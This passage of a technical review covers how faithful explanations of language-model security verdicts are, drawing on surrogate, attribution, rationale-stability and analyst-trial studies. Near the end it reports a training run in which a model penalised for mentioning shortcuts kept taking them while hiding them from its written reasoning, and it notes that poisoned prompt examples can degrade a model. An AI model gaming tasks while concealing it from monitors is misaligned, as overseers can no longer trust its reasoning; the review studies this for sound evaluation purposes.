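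The researchers measured attributions by removing one segment of the prompt at a time and recording how much the log-odds changed. For example, if removing the sentence with the link lowered an email's log-odds of "malicious" from 2.2 to 0.4, that sentence's attribution would be 1.8.

They then compared pairs of models using the squared correlation, r². Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds over all prompts, and attribution fidelity is the r² between their attributions over all removed segments. An r² of 1 means one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's. Unlike the R² of a fitted surrogate, r² isn't affected by a difference in scale, which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds went beyond 30 while those of the 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed below 10.

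### Agreement on answers and on attributions

The medians over all 55 pairs of models were as follows.

| Text removed at a time | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| One word | 0.719 | 0.168 |

At the sentence level, attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair. It ranged from 0.031 to 0.826 and was highest between two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. The median was only slightly higher for surrogates from the same family (0.489) than for those from a different family (0.439).

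Random variation between runs doesn't explain the shortfall, because repeated runs put the highest achievable attribution fidelity at 0.913 or more for every pair. Two models' attributions can also agree for reasons unrelated to what a segment says. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same position, the same true answer and the same answers from both models, an r² of 0.175 remained. Nearly all of it came from the question, because removing the question pushes every model away from its answer. For sentences of the passage alone, the r² after shuffling was 0.017, compared with a measured fidelity of 0.404. The models therefore do agree about content, but one model's attributions account for less than half of the variation in another's.

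For single words, they account for about a sixth. The drop was just as large between open models, whose outputs don't vary between runs, so noise can't be the cause. Highlighting the individual words that affected an open model's output would show an analyst little about which words affected a closed model's.

Access to the models' attention weights did not solve the problem. These weights show how much a model draws on each earlier token as it computes the next one, and many people read them as explanations. The five open models had very similar attention weights, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. This is partly because attention is never negative, while a sentence can push the answer either way. Attention is a modest guide to how much a sentence matters, but it gives almost no indication of which answer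 the sentence favours. Average attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of attributions, regardless of direction, and about 14% for passage sentences.

The researchers also kept the text the same and replaced the models' standing instructions with ten alternatives, using 400 problems about whether one statement follows from another. The models' log-odds became more alike, and average prediction fidelity rose from 0.385 to 0.480. But the shift in one model's log-odds explained only about 9% of the shift in another's. An operator who wants to know how a reworded policy will affect a closed guard model should probably test that model rather than an open substitute.

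### How much of the gap comes from agreeing on the answer

Much of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises because models that know the answers have correlated log-odds, even if they differ on which questions are doubtful. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models often reach the same answer for different reasons. Suppose that two models give log-odds of about +5 when the true answer is "true" and about −5 when it is "false", and that each varies randomly and independently around these values with a standard deviation of 1. Their r² over all the questions is about 0.92 because both models know the answers, but it is zero within either group because their doubts are unrelated. Attributions largely avoid this effect because each one is a difference between two versions of the same prompt.

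Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the sentence-level comparison within groups of questions.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| True answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| True answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

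The gap nearly closes among questions with the same true answer. It reverses when these are limited to questions that both models got right, with prediction fidelity the higher of the two in only 3 of 55 pairs for "true" and 2 of 55 for "false". These last two rows also need some caution, because this restriction discards all log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and a narrower range of values usually lowers a correlation.

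The claim that models agree on the answer but not on the reasons holds for the pooled data but not within the groups. Attribution fidelity itself changed much less, staying between 0.43 and 0.56 in every row of the table. It is the more important figure for explaining a closed model with an open one, and it is moderate at best. Prediction fidelity is still a good way to choose between surrogates, because pairs with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

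### When one sentence carries the answer

A surrogate with an average of 0.45 could be mediocre on every case, or good on some and useless on others. Chlenski and colleagues found the latter when they used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to explain GPT-4o. For each question, they checked whether the same sentence of the passage had the largest attribution in both models. They also ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence.

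In the top third of this ranking, the two models had the same key sentence 82% of the time. In the other two thirds, they agreed 47% of the time, and a random pick would have matched 29% of the time. Picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's key sentence in 63% of the top third, so a good part of the agreement there can be achieved without a model.

The ranking is practical because it uses only the open model. A team could compute it for each case and show the surrogate's explanation only when one sentence dominates. The pattern held for all six hosted models, with matches of 76% to 86% in the top third, and was similar when the 8-billion-parameter Llama replaced Qwen. On the same questions, two hosted models matched each other 78% of the time, so Qwen explained GPT-4o about as well as another hosted model would have. Qwen's confidence could not replace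 the ranking, since the median match over the six hosted models was 57% where Qwen was most confident and 61% elsewhere.

The method worked much better when the surrogate answered "true" than when it answered "false". "True" made up more than four fifths of the surrogate's answers in the top third, and where it answered "false", the match in the top third was only 53% to 68%. A passage can state in one sentence that something is true, but "false" often follows from what the passage leaves out, and removing sentences can't reveal a missing one. A "benign" verdict also often depends on something being absent. The mail login alert, for instance, was harmless partly because the logs showed no failed logins. Surrogates will therefore probably explain flagged alerts better than dismissed ones, although nobody has run this test on alerts.

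Surrogates also do badly at explaining mistakes that only the closed model makes. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the key sentences in the top third matched 66% to 80% of the time. They matched only 40% to 49% of the time when Qwen was right, no better than outside the top third. An analyst most needs an explanation when the closed model is wrong, but Qwen could often locate the cause only if it had made the same mistake. When the two models disagreed, the analyst would at least see the conflicting verdicts and have a reason to check the case by hand.

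### Cheap proxies that predict labels

A second line of work reports much higher fidelity. With 1,000 altered inputs per explanation, using LIME or Kernel SHAP to explain 50 decisions by GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost upwards of $100. To avoid this expense, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, fitted explanations to a small proxy model and used those explanations for the large one. (A different team measured the calibration of guard models.) Across 12 models, Liu, Yu and colleagues report over 90% fidelity at 11% of the cost.

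Two checks decide when to use the proxy. The first applies to a whole task. The team runs both kinds of explanation on a sample of up to 50 cases and computes, for each case,

d = fidelity of proxy explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the large model's own explanation

A t-test must then show, with 99% confidence, that the average of d is above zero. For each new case, the second check requires both models to give the same answer. If they don't, the team pays for an explanation of the large model itself.

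Of the proxies that the first check approved, 98.9% met the 90% standard. The check also rejected some good proxies, approving 76% to 80% of the adequate ones for LIME and at least 96% for Kernel SHAP. Savings varied by task. For GPT-4o on exam questions, even the best proxy on local hardware cost about 18% of the original amount.

This result doesn't conflict with the median attribution fidelity of 0.451, because Liu and colleagues measured something different. Their fidelity is the share of altered inputs on which the fitted explanation predicts the large model's label. The "over 90%" is relative to how well the large model's own explanation does on the same test, and it covers only cases where both models gave the same answer to the original input.

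An explanation can pass such a test while pointing to the wrong part of the text. Suppose a large model still labels 850 of 1,000 altered versions of an email as phishing. One explanation puts most of its weight on the link, as the large model does, and another puts it on the urgent wording. If both predict "phishing" for every version, both match the large model 85% of the time. The second then has a relative fidelity of 100%, even though an analyst relying on it would look at the wrong sentence.

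The results for movie-review sentences suggest that this effect is large. LIME explanations of the weakest model, a Qwen with half a billion parameters, predicted that model's own labels 98.8% of the time, the highest rate for any Qwen or Llama model tested, but predicted GPT-4o mini's labels only 12.7% of the time. The most likely reason is that the small model gave almost every altered sentence the same label, while GPT-4o mini usually gave the other one. If so, always guessing that other label would predict GPT-4o mini's labels about 87% of the time. Explanations of a Qwen with 3 billion parameters did only slightly better, at 91%. The margin was wider for GPT-4o, at about 74% for the constant guess and 89% for explanations of the best small Qwen.

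The two studies are therefore compatible, because a cheap model's explanation can predict an expensive model's labels nearly as well as the expensive model's own explanation does, even when the two models' attributions agree only moderately. The studies also used different cases, which accounts for some of the apparent conflict. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, median attribution fidelity rose to 0.586.

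In a more direct test of the attributions, on a problem close to security, Liu and colleagues added poisoned examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy at judging reviews fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the proxy's attributions and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% after random removal. A proxy can therefore find harmful material when the units are whole examples and the harm is strong. Finding which phrase made a closed model flag an email is harder, and the lower figures for sentences and words are a better guide to how well a proxy would do it.

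### Long documents

On long inputs, explanations can fail to meet even the easier standard. A follow-up paper, *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations of GPT-4o's answers to yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. It scored each explanation by deleting the words the explanation ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of GPT-4o's answer fell. Ordinary LIME scored zero with 1,000 altered versions of the document, as did a pure proxy explanation with 10,000.

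They call the cause "attribution dilution". When a few thousand samples have to cover thousands of words, each word's estimated weight is mostly noise, and the few words that matter can't be told apart from the rest. Ten thousand samples were probably too few to explain even the pure proxy, so its zero is weak evidence about whether the proxy and GPT-4o rely on the same words.

In Focus-LIME, the proxy scores paragraphs, keeps the most important ones, splits them into sentences and repeats the process until only a short region remains. The method then masks words only inside that region, keeps the rest of the document fixed and fits LIME to the large model's own answers. On the contracts, deleting the 10 highest-ranked words lowered the probability of GPT-4o's answer by 0.22 on average, and deleting 100 lowered it by 0.75. On the scientific papers, the drops were 0.10 and 0.41.

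The cheaper proxy found the right region about as well as GPT-4o. On contracts, the average drop was 0.481 with the proxy and 0.489 when GPT-4o also did the narrowing. This fits the Meta results, in which models agreed much more about sentences than about words. For a long incident record, it would be sensible to use an open model to find the relevant entries and then query the closed model about the details within them.

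Lawyers had marked the relevant evidence in the contracts. When the method selected twice as many words as the lawyers had, it included 91% of the words they marked. This suggests the method can help readers find the important clause, but it doesn't measure fidelity, because GPT-4o could have based its answer on a different clause. A faithful explanation would then have disagreed with the lawyers.

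### Two problems with the score itself

A fidelity score depends on which altered inputs are used to compute it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on an artificial problem with two features and chose 50 points where the network was almost evenly split between two classes. For each point, Burger fitted a surrogate to random variations of that point and tested it on new ones.

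| Distance from the explained point | Share of test samples | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| Middle | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| Far | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall figure is the average of the three regions, weighted by their shares. The region that the explanation is supposed to describe has the worst fit and hardly affects the total. Burger also compared the surrogate with a constant guess:

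skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / constant guess's disagreement)

Averaged over the 50 points, skill was 0.742 overall but 0.258 near each point. The same problem arises with a hundred-word email. If each masking removes about half the words, almost none of the test inputs resemble the email the analyst is reading, so a surrogate with a high R² over those maskings may still mispredict the effect of changing one sentence.

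Some altered inputs could not exist. When Burger added random noise to five numerical columns of census records, 73% of the altered records broke a physical constraint, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help. Altered logs can also be impossible, for example if a login is removed but the session it opened remains. A surrogate may match the model on such records and still predict its behaviour on real ones poorly.

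*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can also be faithful to a model and still miss what makes the model accurate. In one experiment on predicting medical insurance costs, a small neural network had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs, and a plain linear model trained on the same data had 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network matched its predictions with an R² of 0.92 but had only 0.67 against the true costs, which was worse than the plain linear model.

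The remaining 8% of the network's behaviour evidently contained much of its advantage. Fidelity weights each part of that behaviour by how much it varies, whether or not it improves the predictions. In a second experiment, on house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 both for ordinary districts and for the richest tenth, which the network had not seen in training. The surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the ordinary districts but more accurately in the richest ones, and this reversal could not be detected from the fidelity scores.

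Both sets of experiments used small models and no text, so their results don't show how large these problems are in language models. But the same arithmetic applies generally, which is also why a surrogate that labels every alert "benign" can agree with a triage model on nearly every alert.

### Models that reveal no log-probabilities

Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because users couldn't get log-probabilities from either. The newest closed models they could measure, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, date from 2025, and both proxy studies used GPT-4o. These studies therefore didn't measure, for the Claude and GPT-5 families, how well an open model's log-odds or attributions match theirs, how often the key sentence is the same, or whether a small model can find the right region of a long document. The results for older models may not carry over, since newer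 ones could rely on combinations of evidence that small open models don't pick up.

Even when an interface returns log-probabilities, the log-odds can't always be computed. If a model is nearly certain of one label, the other can fall outside the 19 most likely tokens. This happened for about 15% of segments with GPT-4.1 on BoolQ. The researchers excluded these segments, so their results for hosted models underrepresent the most confident answers. In alert triage, confident "benign" verdicts could make up most of the queue.

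The study also read the first token of each answer, with no reasoning before it. Many triage agents reason first, which makes the label nearly certain however good or bad the reasoning is. Removing a log record might then change the reasoning without visibly changing the label's log-odds. To measure the effect properly, a team would have to rerun the reasoning many times with and without the record.

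When a model returns only a verdict, removing one sentence from an alert rarely changes that verdict, so a single run before and after will usually show no effect. Repeated runs can reveal smaller changes in how often the model returns each verdict, but many are needed. Distinguishing a 95% rate of "malicious" from a 90% rate at two standard errors takes about 220 runs of each version. Testing each part of a ten-part alert would take about 2,400 runs, including those for the full alert.

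The screening test for proxies is easier to adapt because its fidelity score needs only labels, and LIME can be fitted to labels too. A team could run the test on a closed model without log-probabilities, using up to 50 cases with about 1,000 queries each, and reuse the answers to screen several proxies. This would show whether a proxy's explanations predict the closed model's verdicts. To check whether the explanations identify the right sentence, the team would still have to remove that sentence and query the closed model again.

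## Consistency of explanations across runs, methods and written reasons

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can explain the same alert differently from one run to the next. Suppose a triage agent judges the mail login malicious in two separate runs. It cites how close together the logins came in the first run and the hour of the night in the second. The first explanation will lead an analyst to look for a mail program that keeps reconnecting, and the second to look up the employee's working hours. Chance therefore decides what the analyst checks, and someone who sees only one run can't notice this.

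A consistent explanation may still be wrong. A program that highlighted the sender's address in every email would be perfectly consistent, but an analyst would learn nothing about the model from it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a less obvious case with language models that ranked genes using the results of a statistical analysis. Their outputs were often highly stable across runs but agreed poorly with the statistical reference. A consistency test can therefore rule out an explanation but does little to show that it is correct.

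### The same case, many times

In *Assessing the Stability of LLM-Generated Explanations in Network Security via Repeated Sampling*, Turner, Gulum and Kantardžić (2026) had four open language models, running locally, judge and explain each of 360 network flows 30 times, for a total of 43,200 answers. The flows, each a summary of one connection between two machines, came from the public dataset UNSW-NB15.

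To measure how much the verdicts varied, they used entropy:

entropy = − sum over verdicts of p × log2(p)

Here p is the share of runs that returned a given verdict. With two possible verdicts, entropy is 0 if all 30 runs return the same one, 0.47 if they split 27 to 3, and 1 if they split evenly.

Rationales are harder to compare, because two texts can make the same point in different words. Turner and colleagues converted each rationale into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then analysed how the embeddings for a flow were spread around their average, the centroid. A rationale far from the centroid gives an unusual account of the flow.

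Models that seemed accurate in a single run could still differ in how stable their verdicts and explanations were. The instability was often limited to isolated outliers on particular flows, while the other runs gave similar explanations. An average can hide these outliers. If 29 rationales have a similarity of 0.95 to the centroid and one has 0.30, the average is still 0.93. Rerunning an alert a few times will probably miss them too. If one run in 30 produces a strange rationale, five runs have only about a 16% chance of including at least one.

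Two explanations can have similar embeddings but lead an analyst to opposite conclusions. For example, "the logs show failed logins" and "the logs show no failed logins" share nearly all their words. Channel Insider's *RSAC on LLM Consistency and Cybersecurity Trust* (2026) describes an RSAC analysis that found that consistency metrics for language models often don't match how people perceive reliability.

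*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often verdicts alone change between runs. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words, unrelated to temperature scaling). For 18% to 28% of the prompts, the decision to refuse changed between combinations. A prompt counts as changed if even one of the 20 decisions differs, so a single run would differ from the usual verdict less often than 18% to 28% of the time. Larger current models may be steadier.

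An operator can remove most of this variation by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most probable word every time. The analyst would then see nearly the same rationale on every run, but it would be no more likely to describe what drove the verdict.

### Agreement between attribution methods

Attribution methods can also give different answers for the same case. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, made the classic comparison. They applied six methods to four neural networks: two that detect malicious Android apps, one for malicious PDF files, and one, VulDeePecker, for vulnerable source code. They measured agreement by the overlap between two lists of top-ranked features:

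overlap = number of features on both lists / length of each list

Each list had 10 features, or 50 for the Android detector with the longest inputs. The top features differed considerably between methods, and for VulDeePecker every method chose a different top 10.

In one example, a program copies 100 characters into a space meant for 50. LIME highlighted the copying command. Integrated Gradients highlighted an earlier command that fills the source text with a repeated letter. LIME scored that earlier command as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would find LIME's explanation more natural, because the copying causes the overflow. But the explanation is supposed to show what the detector relied on, and a detector can correctly flag a program for reasons unrelated to the actual flaw.

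To test this, Warnecke and colleagues removed the top-ranked features step by step and recorded how far the network's score for its original label fell. They also ran each method three times on the same inputs. The results of four of the methods for VulDeePecker are below.

| Method | Overlap between runs | Score remaining after removals (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.446 | 0.571 |
| SHAP | 0.440 | 0.869 |
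| Simple gradients | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.574 |

Simple gradients produced the same explanation in every run, but removing the features they ranked highest barely lowered the score. LIME's list of features changed by more than half between runs, but those features mattered much more to the score. The perfect stability of the two gradient methods is expected because they repeat a fixed calculation, while LIME and SHAP depend on random samples.

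LIME was least stable on the longest inputs. Some Android apps had about 520,000 instructions, and LIME used 500 altered copies of each app. On average, two runs on the same app shared about 2 of their top 50 instructions. More copies would probably help but would take more computation.

An explanation can also fail to identify any important features. In the other Android detector, a few features were enough to make an app look malicious, so removing features at random from a benign app almost never changed its label. Without label changes, LIME and SHAP have nothing to fit. For 69% of benign apps, fewer than 5% of the altered copies changed label. For one benign app, SHAP gave every feature a weight of zero. An analyst reviewing dismissed alerts could have the same problem.

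Agreement among surrogates can also be misleading. Warnecke and colleagues trained three surrogate networks to imitate an Android malware detector and compared the top 10 features. The surrogates had an overlap of about 0.85 with each other but only about 0.7 with the original detector. Someone who saw only the surrogates would have overestimated how well they explained the detector.

In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) showed conflicting explanations to security experts. In one test, a network had flagged a sequence of ten log events as abnormal. Three explanation methods gave the most weight to the first event, a routine message about receiving data, and three others to a message about a process ending. The first choice surprised a specialist in such logs, who thought the second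 was right and wanted to know the level of confidence in each method's ranking.

A malware specialist who saw eight rankings for malicious PDF files would use only the methods that ranked the average position of images first. This choice is understandable, but it favors explanations that match the specialist's knowledge of malware. If the classifier relied on something an expert would consider silly, the specialist would discard the explanation that revealed it.

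### Why agreement varies

More recent work has examined when methods agree. Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, compared SHAP and LIME on three collections of network traffic, using a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a small neural network. They counted how many of the top five features the two methods shared, including a feature only if both methods showed it pushing the verdict in the same direction. A stricter measure compared the two lists in order and stopped counting at the first mismatch. If SHAP ranks failed logins, bytes sent, port, duration and protocol, and LIME gives the same features and directions but swaps the second and third, the first measure gives 5 out of 5 and the stricter one gives 1 out of 5.

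Agreement between SHAP and LIME depended heavily on the data. With the random forest and the looser measure, it was nearly perfect on traffic from connected devices and lower on the other two datasets. Dietz and colleagues suspected that correlated features caused the disagreement. If the number of packets and the number of bytes rise together, SHAP may pick one and LIME the other, and both explanations can be valid. An analyst would check much the same thing either way, so the disagreement would do little harm.

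They tested this by training classifiers on only ten selected features. On artificial data, removing duplicated features raised agreement as expected. On real traffic, the gains were modest and agreement sometimes fell. In one artificial test, choosing the ten features at random produced the best agreement by the strict measure but much less accurate classifiers, so tuning a system for agreement could produce a worse detector. Dietz and colleagues suspect that the classifiers trained on random features had only one useful feature left, so both methods put it first.

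Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) made tiny changes to network traffic from connected devices and compared the top five features before and after. For a random forest, the average overlap was 0.89, measured as shared features divided by all features on either list. Two lists that differ in one feature score 0.67, so an average of 0.89 would fit about two thirds of the lists staying identical and one third changing by one feature. Explanations of small tree-based classifiers can therefore be fairly stable, but this is weak evidence about language models reading text.

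Updating the model can also make its explanations inconsistent. *False Sense of Security* (2023), which studied classifiers for malware-generated domain names, argues that explanations for the same kind of case should stay similar after an update, or they will confuse analysts. This seems right when the update doesn't change the model's behaviour, but if the model now relies on different evidence, a faithful explanation has to change.

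### Explanations written by a language model

In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) compared explanations written by language models with those from SHAP and LIME. They trained random forests on three network traffic datasets, then asked GPT-5 and the smaller open model GPT-OSS-20B which features drove the predictions. The language models received a description of the classifier and its features, 50 rows of data, and 50 rows of predictions with the true labels. The researchers scored each language model by the share of its top three features that were also in the top three of SHAP or LIME.

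| Dataset | Number of features | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-20B | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The last column is not from the study but follows from the number of features. Averaged over the seven traffic classes in the three datasets, GPT-5 scored 0.67, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.33, no better than the 0.34 expected from choosing features at random.

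The mistakes followed a pattern. In the first dataset, both models overstated the importance of the user agent, the text by which a browser or bot identifies itself, although SHAP gave it almost no weight. The user agent sounds relevant to detecting bots, and the models seem to have relied on that plausibility instead of evidence about the classifier.

Adding the SHAP and LIME results to the prompt substantially improved agreement, as expected, since the models could then copy the answer. Putting these results into words may still be a good use for a language model, because 35 of 38 participants preferred one of the resulting texts to the plots alone. The study is weaker evidence of how well a model explains its own verdicts, because GPT-5 was describing another classifier from a small sample and could not query it. SHAP and LIME are also imperfect standards.

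### Testing a written rationale

Security products most often explain a verdict to analysts with a written rationale, like the paragraph from Microsoft's phishing agent. A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict. A model that writes its verdict first, as OpenAI's guide recommends, can't have based that verdict on the text that follows. The rationale might still describe the evidence that led to the verdict, but testing this requires changing the input.

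One way to test a model's written reasons is to add something to the input that might influence its verdict. Suppose a triage agent calls an alert benign in 40 of 100 runs. A tester adds a note that another analyst closed a similar alert last week, and the agent now calls it benign in 90 of 100 runs. The note has changed at least 50 verdicts. If only 10 of the rationales mention the note, at least 40 omit it even though it changed the verdict.

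The tester can also remove a reason that the rationale cites. If it mentions urgent wording, for example, the tester rewrites the email calmly and checks the verdict and the new rationale. The new rationale will probably stop mentioning urgency, but that only shows that the model processed the new text. If the verdict stays the same, urgency was not necessary for it. Urgency might still have been sufficient, as with the filter that needed only one of two phrases, so the tester should also try removing the email's link, alone and together with the urgency. The tester needs to run each version several times because a rationale can change by chance.

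(LAMP, which varies the weights on a model's stated reasons, tests whether its statements are consistent with each other and leaves the email itself alone.)

When a model writes its reasoning before its verdict, a tester can change the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes. Yaldiz and colleagues did this, and nearly all the verdicts flipped to match the new reasoning, so the verdicts clearly depended on the written argument. But this test can't show why the model wrote its original argument. The cause could have been a detail of the alert that the model never mentioned.

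Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), measures such omissions in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

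In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run, though it comes from one small run that did not involve security verdicts.

Developers of triage models could create similar pressure if they reward rationales for looking sound. CrowdStrike's researchers, for instance, discarded training analyses that revealed the model had been given the answer. This filtering is not a penalty, but it also favours analyses that leave out what led to the label. Nobody has shown that it had the same effect in CrowdStrike's case.

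Anyone who controls the model or the input can also manipulate a post-hoc explanation, so a reviewer should be more careful when they would gain from a wrong decision.

### Rationales as claims to check

A rationale can be useful even if it did not influence the verdict. The rationale for the DocuSign email was that a link led to a domain the company did not own. An analyst can check that in a minute, and if it is true, it is strong evidence of phishing no matter what the model relied on.

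A true claim about an email is stronger evidence of an attack when the feature it describes is much more common in malicious emails than in harmless ones. Suppose 12% of reported emails are malicious, so the odds that one is malicious are 0.136. If such links appear in 60% of malicious emails and 1% of harmless ones, finding one multiplies the odds by 60 and raises the probability to 89%. If urgent wording appears in 70% of malicious emails and 35% of harmless ones, finding it only doubles the odds and raises the probability to 21%. Both claims may be true and equally well written, but the first is much stronger evidence.

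This defence of rationales works when the analyst can check the claims against something other than the model's text, and when the claims would support the verdict if true. "The sender's domain is four days old" meets both conditions, unlike "The overall pattern is suspicious", which meets neither. The analyst also needs time to check the claims and has to actually do it, and trials with people are needed to establish whether this happens.

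A model's rationale can mislead even when every claim in it is true, because the model may list only what supports its verdict. The agent that misread the mail login was correct about the rapid logins but did not mention that there were no failed or outside logins, which cleared the account. An analyst could have checked every sentence, found no error in the evidence, and still reached the wrong conclusion. One way to find such omissions is to add a second agent that looks for objections, as Tsegai and colleagues' system does.

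If a rationale includes a claim that something is absent, such as failed logins, the analyst has to check which machine and which hours the agent searched, because a search of the wrong machine or hours could also return nothing.

Variation between runs matters less for this purpose and can help. If one run cites the link, another the sender's address and a third the urgent wording, the analyst has three claims to check instead of one. The same variation would be a serious defect in a rationale meant to report what caused the verdict, because the analyst would not know which run to believe.

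The defence applies to the decision about one email or alert, but not to questions about the model. The invented filter, which relied on the age of the sender's domain, flagged an email from a newly opened dental practice. If its rationale cited urgent wording, an analyst could check the wording, find an ordinary appointment reminder and release the email. But the rationale would give the analyst no reason to check domain age, and the filter would keep blocking emails from other new businesses.

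## Controlled trials with security analysts

In the most informative trials, researchers deliberately mix wrong verdicts with right ones and count how many analysts follow the wrong ones, to find out whether analysts check a rationale's claims or simply accept them. Bono did this with Microsoft's phishing agent in 2025.

### How Microsoft's trial worked

Bono started with 93 emails, picked at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created ten missed attacks and five false alarms for analysts to catch. To create a missed attack, Bono changed a malicious email's verdict to "not malicious" and attached a rationale that suited a harmless email of the same kind. A fake Microsoft 365 notice, for example, got the rationale that the agent had written for a genuine one.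 Bono also checked that nothing in the borrowed text obviously contradicted the email.

The trial used 167 security analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails, of which 23 had correct verdicts (19 harmless, 4 malicious) and two had planted errors, one of each kind. Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no AI.
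- The Blind group (59) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.
- The Aware group (56) saw the same order as the Blind group, along with the agent's verdicts, its rationales and a statement of how accurate it was.

Analysts chose "malicious" or "not malicious" for each email and could not go back. Bono ranked them by multiplying each analyst's speed percentile by their accuracy percentile, and paid those who worked in good faith between $35 and $85 according to rank. This gave analysts a reason to hurry, as they would have in a real queue.

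### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono measured productivity as the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identified per minute. The Aware group judged all 25 emails, but the calculation includes only those the agent had flagged, because the live product closes the rest. Bono then varied the share of malicious emails and the agent's accuracy.

| Share malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Productivity, compared with Control | Gain from not reading cleared emails | Gain from seeing verdicts, rationales and accuracy |
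|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

The headline figure of 6.5 assumes an agent that never makes a mistake. The agent got all 11 malicious emails right, but an agent that catches only 80% of attacks would also do that about 9% of the time. Bono writes that 80% is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples, so 5.0 is probably a better estimate for a typical stream of reported emails.

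Most of the gain comes from having fewer emails to read. When 11.8% of emails are malicious, an analyst without AI has to read about 8.5 emails to find each malicious one. At the trial's average speeds, that means finding roughly one attack every 25 minutes. A filter with no false alarms cuts the reading to one email per attack, whether or not the analyst knows the filter exists.

Bono used the Blind group to measure this part separately, calculating how productive those analysts would have been if they had read only the flagged emails. Letting the agent close emails accounted for 78% to 87% of the gain. Seeing the verdicts, rationales and accuracy statement accounted for the other 13% to 22%, so the explanations contributed at most about a fifth.

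The verdicts also changed how analysts spent their time. The Aware group spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the Control group. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) On each harmless email, the Aware group spent 1.8 minutes and the Control group 2.4, though that difference could be due to chance.

### What happened when the agent was wrong

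The Control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdicts, so its results show how hard the emails were.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless | Not malicious | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
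| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | Not malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% without the agent. Each analyst saw only one such email, but the difference of 29 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 12 to 46 points.

The difference in false alarms was only 6 points and not statistically significant. The same rough calculation gives an interval from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more, so the study could easily have missed a substantial effect. This result is too imprecise to support Bono's conclusion that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking. The extra time the Aware group spent on malicious emails is better evidence that these analysts were still investigating.

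### Why an accurate probability did not reveal the missed attack

The Aware group knew that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. This figure was the same for all 20 cleared emails, so it could not help anyone find the one the agent had wrongly cleared.

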